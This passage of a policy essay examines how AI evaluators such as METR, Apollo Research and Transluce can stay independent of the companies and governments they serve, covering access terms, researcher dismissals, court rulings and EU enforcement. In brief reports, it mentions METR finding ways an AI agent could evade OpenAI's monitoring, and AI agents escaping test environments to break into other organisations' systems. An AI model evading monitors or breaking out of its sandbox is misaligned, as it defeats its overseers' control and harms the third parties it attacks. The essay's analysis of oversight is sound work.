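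Some critics think this dependence makes the arrangement worthless. Before the November reports, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. He quoted METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, and he argued that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. He is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and the ties are a real conflict of interest. But his conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check seems too strong now that a report has disputed one of Anthropic's central safety judgments.

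### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's promise on 12 September with a similar one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms looked much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since it was mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers.

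Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed with the criticism of its access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce took no payment, and its staff would have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They could ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve each staff member and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

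The most important restriction is that Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about it. Apollo argued for early access on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in such models, and under this rule Transluce could not tell the public about them. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted report, so a body with authority over the company would be warned.

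Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

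| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models and selected records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
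| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes a weakness that the company needs time to fix, as is normal in computer security. But a few months can be long enough for a new model to replace the one in the report. The company can then say, as radio manufacturers could in 1923, that the faults were in an older product.

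Still, all three evaluators can tell readers something about what they could not see or publish. The US centre has not said whether its agreements allow it to do even that.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator inside a company learns much from the people who work there, so it matters what they feel free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

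The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he and his colleagues had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers told METR and what instructions the researchers had. A company has good reason to have rules about who can share its secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But those rules can keep the evaluator from learning what it most needs to know, and the company alone decides how strictly to enforce them. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a policy that was too strict for the work OpenAI had asked METR to do.

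METR still criticised OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI extended its monitoring and within a month had provisionally agreed to another similar assessment. METR does not seem to have lost access by publishing these adverse findings.

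The dismissals may affect OpenAI's employees more than they affect METR, since a company can punish its own staff far more easily than it can justify shutting out a well-known evaluator. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions more carefully, or refer them to a manager. An employee has to make a statement before Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

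## Which protections would keep an AI testing body independent?

METR and the other private evaluators work inside AI companies under agreements that the companies can end. A legislature can make a public testing body's independence more secure by writing its purpose into law, requiring companies to supply their models and limiting who can dismiss its staff. Each protection secures only one or two of the seven controls: the choice of tests, method, conclusions, publication, staff, money and access. In the United States, lawmakers also have to work around a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that widened the president's power to dismiss officials.

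### A founding statute

A statute mainly protects the choice of tests, because a minister cannot rewrite a purpose set by the legislature. The US centre has had three names since 2023, and Congress voted on none of them. Executive Order 14409 gave the most sensitive cyber tests to other agencies, also without a vote in Congress.

The transport safety board is the best precedent, since Congress used a statute to take it out of a department that had put pressure on it. But a statute protects a laboratory only against the kinds of interference it covers. Nothing in the Bureau's founding Act of 1901 stopped Weeks from forcing Astin out, and the 1950 revision gave all the Bureau's functions to the secretary of commerce.

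Transformer describes two attempts to legislate for the centre in 2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in the last week of June, would write the centre's existing work into law. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another office in the Commerce Department or to a standalone agency within the department. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would move the centre out of NIST and authorise $100 million for it. Under this bill, the centre would also license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

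By mid-2026 Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced their bill, and a clause overriding state AI laws had put off most Democrats. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

Under either plan, the centre would still answer to the commerce secretary, whose department exists to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have therefore considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War. But Energy has its own commercial ties through a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department would have more reason than Commerce to keep results secret.

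A statute takes years to pass and is hard to correct, so a definition of "frontier model" written in 2026 could soon cover the wrong systems. If the centre licensed auditors, it would also become partly a regulator, which would give companies more reason to fight it and make its director harder to protect.

### A director whom the president cannot dismiss at will

The law can list the only acceptable grounds for dismissing the testing body's director, such as neglect of duty. This secures the body's control over its staff, and indirectly over its conclusions, because a director who cannot be fired over a finding has less reason to soften it. Astin had only custom to protect him in 1953. However, this protection also makes a mediocre director hard to remove.

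In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress cannot protect the heads of the FTC from dismissal by the president. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. He counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court.

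The US centre does none of these things. Roberts accepted that an agency with "no part of the executive power" might fall outside the rule, and he cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which merely help Congress to legislate. A laboratory that measured AI models and reported to Congress might therefore qualify. But Roberts added that Congress could not impose such a body on the president, so lawmakers would probably have to place it outside the executive branch. The nearest existing model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, because the law gives the president no power to dismiss its head.

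Congress may be unable to give one body both a director protected from removal and the power to compel access to models. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and forcing a company to hand over a model looks very much like that.

Congress could also try to protect a less senior official from removal. The law distinguishes principal officers, whose only superior is the president, from inferior officers, who are supervised by other officials. The centre's head works under NIST's director and the commerce secretary, and so is probably an inferior officer at most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers. In two earlier cases, almost a century apart, it had allowed Congress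 to do so when a department head appointed the officer.

Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the ruling, properly read, covers only principal officers. But he notes that Roberts wrote of the president's "subordinates" in general and left out the reassurance about the civil service that Roberts had given in an earlier opinion. A law that let the commerce secretary dismiss the centre's director only for cause could therefore survive in court, though nobody can be confident that it would. Even then, the president could replace a secretary who refused to act, and the secretary could stop a report unless another part of the law prevented it.

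The Federal Reserve's exception is unlikely to protect an AI testing body. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court refused by five votes to four to let the government remove one of the central bank's governors while her case continued. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the majority did not regard the Federal Reserve as exercising executive power. Roberts linked the Federal Reserve's special position to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI laboratory founded in 2023 has no such history.

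#### Should elected officials control a testing body?

The majority in *Slaughter* also argued that presidential control of officials serves democracy, because voters who dislike what the government does know whom to blame and "whom to fire". Roberts added that agencies shielded from the president are still subject to politics because they become more dependent on Congress. The Bureau's experience supports him. Jess Ritchie sent his letters to senators, and a Senate committee published the press release that misrepresented the MIT tests.

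The argument is much stronger for policy than for measurement. Voters can choose a government that accepts more risk from AI in return for faster progress, but their choice does not change how many steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completes. A law can forbid a minister to change a result while leaving the minister free to ignore it or to explain publicly why it does not matter.

The choice of tests is harder to divide this way because it involves both science and priorities. An elected government can reasonably decide that biological weapons deserve more testing than political bias. It could also use that power to stop the body from looking for faults in American models. One compromise would let ministers add subjects to the programme but not remove them, although with a small budget every addition displaces other work.

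Congress can also limit political control without restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of board members for an agency to act, or a majority large enough that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. For a testing body, such a rule could apply to any decision to withhold a report. But these rules can also paralyse an agency, a risk the transport safety board faced in 2026 because of vacancies.

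### A duty to publish by a deadline

A legal duty to publish results by a set date would protect publication directly. At present, officials can often keep a result quiet by doing nothing. With a deadline, they would have to miss it openly or give a reason for the delay. A deadline is also easier to reconcile with *Slaughter* than protecting the director from dismissal, because the president keeps the power to dismiss people. The Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, though a rule for a single laboratory might attract a challenge.

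The best argument for a publication deadline is the British government's silence about the 2001 cladding tests. A legal duty to publish would also ease a testing body's fear of losing future access, since a developer has less reason to punish a tester for publishing what the law requires.

A deadline can also force the body to publish a result too early. In 1942 the Bureau rated Aquella excellent after one summer, but less than a year later none of the test walls deserved that rating. A deadline between those two assessments would have put the first rating in print. The law could allow an interim report, clearly labelled as one, and require the body to send later results to everyone who received it.

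Companies also need a fair chance to correct mistakes before publication, but their comments should not hold up the report. Without that safeguard, repeated objections can take a long time, as they have under Section 6(b). Publishing the company's reply beside the report would be quicker than negotiating every sentence.

#### When a finding is dangerous to publish

The case for secrecy is strongest for two kinds of result. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, criminals could use a full account of the test to exploit it. Even a bare statement that a particular open-weight model is good at designing pathogens could help a terrorist.

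The usual compromise is a classified annex with a public summary. The annex would contain the flaw, the instructions given to the model and anything else that would help someone repeat the attack. The summary would give the model and version, the dates, whether the safeguards were on and how often the model succeeded. UK AISI's December 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that this much can be public, since no one could work out how to repeat the attack from the success rate and the cost.

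An annex protects the public only if the right people decide what goes into it. In a letter his office released in June 2026, Senator Budd noted that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. Budd himself asked for publication only as far as possible, and officials who wanted to withhold an awkward result could easily say that publishing it was not possible.

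Suppose instead that a test ends on 1 March and the law requires a summary by 30 April. The testing body sends a draft to the company and the NSA on 1 April, and each has two weeks to object in writing to particular passages. If the testing body and the NSA still disagree, a small outside panel with security clearance decides. If the panel misses the deadline, the summary comes out without the disputed passage but with a note marking the omission. Congressional committees with clearance receive the annex.

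The panel could allow a delay when the headline finding itself would be dangerous to publish, but the delay should have a public end date, which the centre's reported pause in June 2026 lacked.

### Compulsory access: the European Union's powers

If access is compulsory, a company cannot refuse to have its models tested. Publication also becomes easier, because the company cannot punish a bad report by withholding its next model. The clearest precedent is the transport safety board's power to issue subpoenas. NIST had no such power when it ran its face recognition study, and some companies stayed out.

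The European Union has gone furthest with AI. The European Commission, its executive body, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It exercises them through its AI Office, in three main steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.
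3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market.

A company can be fined just for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. This gives companies a much stronger incentive to cooperate than the voluntary agreements in Washington or London do.

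The Act gives the Commission these powers to investigate companies, and they cover models on the European market. It does not give the Commission a routine right to test every new model for a month before release. A developer that delays its European launch can also delay the Commission's test, even if it already sells the model in the United States.

#### How the Commission has used its powers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in October the European Commission sent both developers requests for more information about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

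Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc's article, dated 6 December, mentions no fine or compulsory evaluation of a model, so the Commission seems to have made little or no use of its strongest powers in their first four months.

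The companies may also have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

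Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The argument is probably strongest if the company was already selling the same model in Europe when the test went wrong. If the exemption prevails, the Commission will have the least power over unreleased models, the ones American and British testers most want to see.

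#### Is the AI Office politically independent?

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Its staff answer to a commissioner, one of the politicians who lead the Commission. National governments nominate commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the office more distance from national politics than the US centre has from the White House.

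But the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. An American president who objected to a fine could threaten tariffs, and the commissioners would have to weigh the AI Office's evidence against the interests of European exporters. They could postpone the decision even after the office had completed a careful investigation. No source reports that this has happened with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a delay from December to January would be ordinary.

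The office is therefore better protected from the companies it examines than from its own political leaders. It resembles the Bureau under the commerce secretary, though the office has far stronger powers. Companies can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine, but that review doesn't protect an official who thinks the fine should have been larger. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the Commission may learn a great deal from a compulsory test and publish little of it.

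#### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

Some evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic, have probably learned more through voluntary access than they would have through a legal demand. A company that expects an investigation may send everything through its lawyers and discourage its engineers from writing down their doubts. Defenders of section 6(b) make a similar argument about manufacturers that report defects.

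The transport safety board's experience suggests that compulsion and cooperation can coexist. The board can issue subpoenas, but manufacturers still send engineers to help, partly because they want to take part in an investigation that will happen with or without them. Voluntary access does not guarantee candour either. OpenAI set much narrower terms for Transluce than Anthropic did for METR, and neither evaluator could insist on broader ones.

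A law could make a basic level of access compulsory and leave the rest to agreement. It might require the company to provide the version it plans to release, another with the safeguards removed, and enough time and computing capacity to test both. Interviews and access to early checkpoints would remain voluntary. The law would prevent an unwilling company from ending the tests, though it couldn't make the company speak frankly with the testers. It would also create a security risk for the company, because a thief could steal any additional copy of a model without safeguards.

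### Secure public funding

Whoever can cut a laboratory's budget can influence its choice of tests and its conclusions without mentioning either. Customers' fees create a similar risk if the laboratory keeps them, as the Building Research Establishment did, unlike the Bureau. Public money can also distort a laboratory's priorities, as military funding did at the Bureau.

The simplest protection is an appropriation that lasts several years. A second is the transport safety board's rule that Congress receives a copy of the board's budget request, so the White House cannot cut the request unnoticed. Multi-year funding gives lawmakers fewer chances to correct a laboratory that wastes money or falls behind. AI testing is also becoming expensive, and UK AISI now needs a more secure network than the one that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into.

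In September 2026 Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a different arrangement for private auditors. Their plan, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would create a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and the firms that audit them. It would work in four ways:

- The clearinghouse would supervise the auditing firms on the government's behalf.
- It would accredit only firms that met minimum standards.
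- Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.
- The clearinghouse would decide which auditor examined which developer.

Assigning the auditors is the best part of the plan. An auditing firm that cannot choose its clients gains little by pleasing one of them, so assignment addresses the fault the Grenfell inquiry found at the Building Research Establishment. Garcia and Siegel Singh cite *Slaughter* as a reason for relying on private auditors, because independent federal agencies will find it harder to do this work themselves.

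The fee is a weaker protection because it is optional. A developer that dislikes the audits can stop paying, much as it can withdraw voluntary access. If only four or five companies provide most of the money, losing one would hurt the whole system. A compulsory levy would solve that problem but would need a stronger law. *Slaughter* also applies to the clearinghouse. If it accredits and oversees firms, a court would probably decide that it exercises executive power, and the president could dismiss its leaders.

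#### Does a small body need a political patron?

A small agency without powerful allies may receive little money and have nobody to defend it. The US centre, for example, has a budget of $10 million. Transformer reports that the centre tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. People closer to the president made it. By this argument, a centre with a patron in the White House is better off than an independent one that officials ignore.

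Patrons do help. Commerce Secretary Averell Harriman protected Condon in 1948, and UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister's office probably explains some of its influence. But patrons defend the results they find useful, and Budd might be less enthusiastic about a damaging report on an American model than he was about the reports on Chinese models.

A testing body is safer with several supporters who want different things from it. Budd and Ro Khanna belong to opposing parties, yet both wanted the centre to publish. Regular testimony to committees in both houses would give more lawmakers a reason to notice if it stopped reporting its findings. But the body would also spend more time on politics, which is a burden for a laboratory with a few dozen scientists.

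### Outside scientific review

Outside review protects a laboratory's methods and conclusions. A minister can still dispute a result, but must then argue with reviewers whose jobs the minister does not control. In 1953 the Bureau had such reviewers in the National Academy of Sciences and on its own Visiting Committee. The committee already had the right to advise Weeks, which shows the value of appointing reviewers before a crisis begins.

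Review also catches mistakes, but NIST's slow response to outside warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG shows that an agency can ignore what reviewers find. Reviewers therefore need a right to a written answer, just as the transportation secretary must reply to the safety board within 90 days.

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed outside review of the tests under Executive Order 14409. The NSA director both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and applies it, and Liu's plan, published by the Federation of American Scientists, is meant to offset that double role. The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluations. These centres are private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

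Liu argues that these laboratories have secure facilities and suitable staff, and that their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need AI developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She would also have NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive early access to a model.

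Her plan would have assessors check the NSA's technical judgments, and it would probably work fairly quickly because the contracts already exist. But it would make the assessors more independent of the AI companies than of the NSA. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A research centre that depends on the department for most of its income may hesitate to tell one of the department's agencies that its threshold is wrong. Including at least one reviewer chosen by the National Academy of Sciences would reduce that problem.

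Liu acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and resources. Delay matters more for AI than it did for batteries. Zay Jeffries's committee reported about seven months after Weeks promised a review, and a company may replace a frontier model sooner than that. A standing panel could work faster, though many of the best-qualified candidates have worked for AI companies or hope to. METR's social ties to the companies it evaluates show how hard it is to find experts without such ties.

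### Protection for staff who object

The last protection, for the scientists themselves, secures control over staff, but it mainly helps reveal interference with the other six controls. For example, if John Kelsey had been able to attach his doubts about Dual_EC_DRBG to the published standard, other cryptographers could have pursued them immediately.

A testing body could let any scientist who worked on a report add a short signed dissent. Dissents about classified results would go into the annex, where the outside panel would read them. The law would also have to forbid retaliation, because in a small team everyone knows who objected. This would sometimes protect a scientist who does poor work or delay a sound report. Companies might also fear that staff would reveal company secrets in a dissent, so dissents would have to follow the same confidentiality rules as the report.

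American law already protects some federal employees who object. Most career employees can lose their jobs only for reasons connected with the efficiency of the service. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 covers employees who disclose censorship of research or technical information, but only if they reasonably believe the censorship involves something serious, such as a breach of the law or a specific danger to public safety. A scientist who merely thinks a superior has made a summary too mild might not qualify.

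These rights have become less certain. The Trump administration has argued that the president's constitutional powers override civil service law. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reports that a federal district judge, Jesse Furman, rejected that argument in October, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, thinks that this decision and a similar one should help other career staff who received the same kind of dismissal letter, though he has an interest in that reading because he represents dismissed employees. According to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026), an appeals court was due to consider another case, over two immigration judges, in the autumn.

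Even a strong legal right may be enforced too late to help. Dismissed employees usually have to appeal first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member federal body. Bednar writes that the board has largely deferred to the president and has held that it cannot apply the civil service law to certain employees. He also describes a case in which Judge William Alsup found that the government had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary workers but did not order their reinstatement, because many had found other jobs and their agencies had changed. The US centre had many probationary staff in early 2025, and a laboratory that small could lose much of its expertise before a court ruled.

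Employees who keep their jobs may still be afraid to report misconduct. In a recent survey that Bednar cites, only 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, compared with 72 percent in 2024. The questions were not identical and the surveys may have reached different groups, but the wording alone probably does not explain such a large drop. A scientist at the centre who found that someone had altered a result would have to decide whether to rely on legal protections that most federal employees no longer seem to trust.
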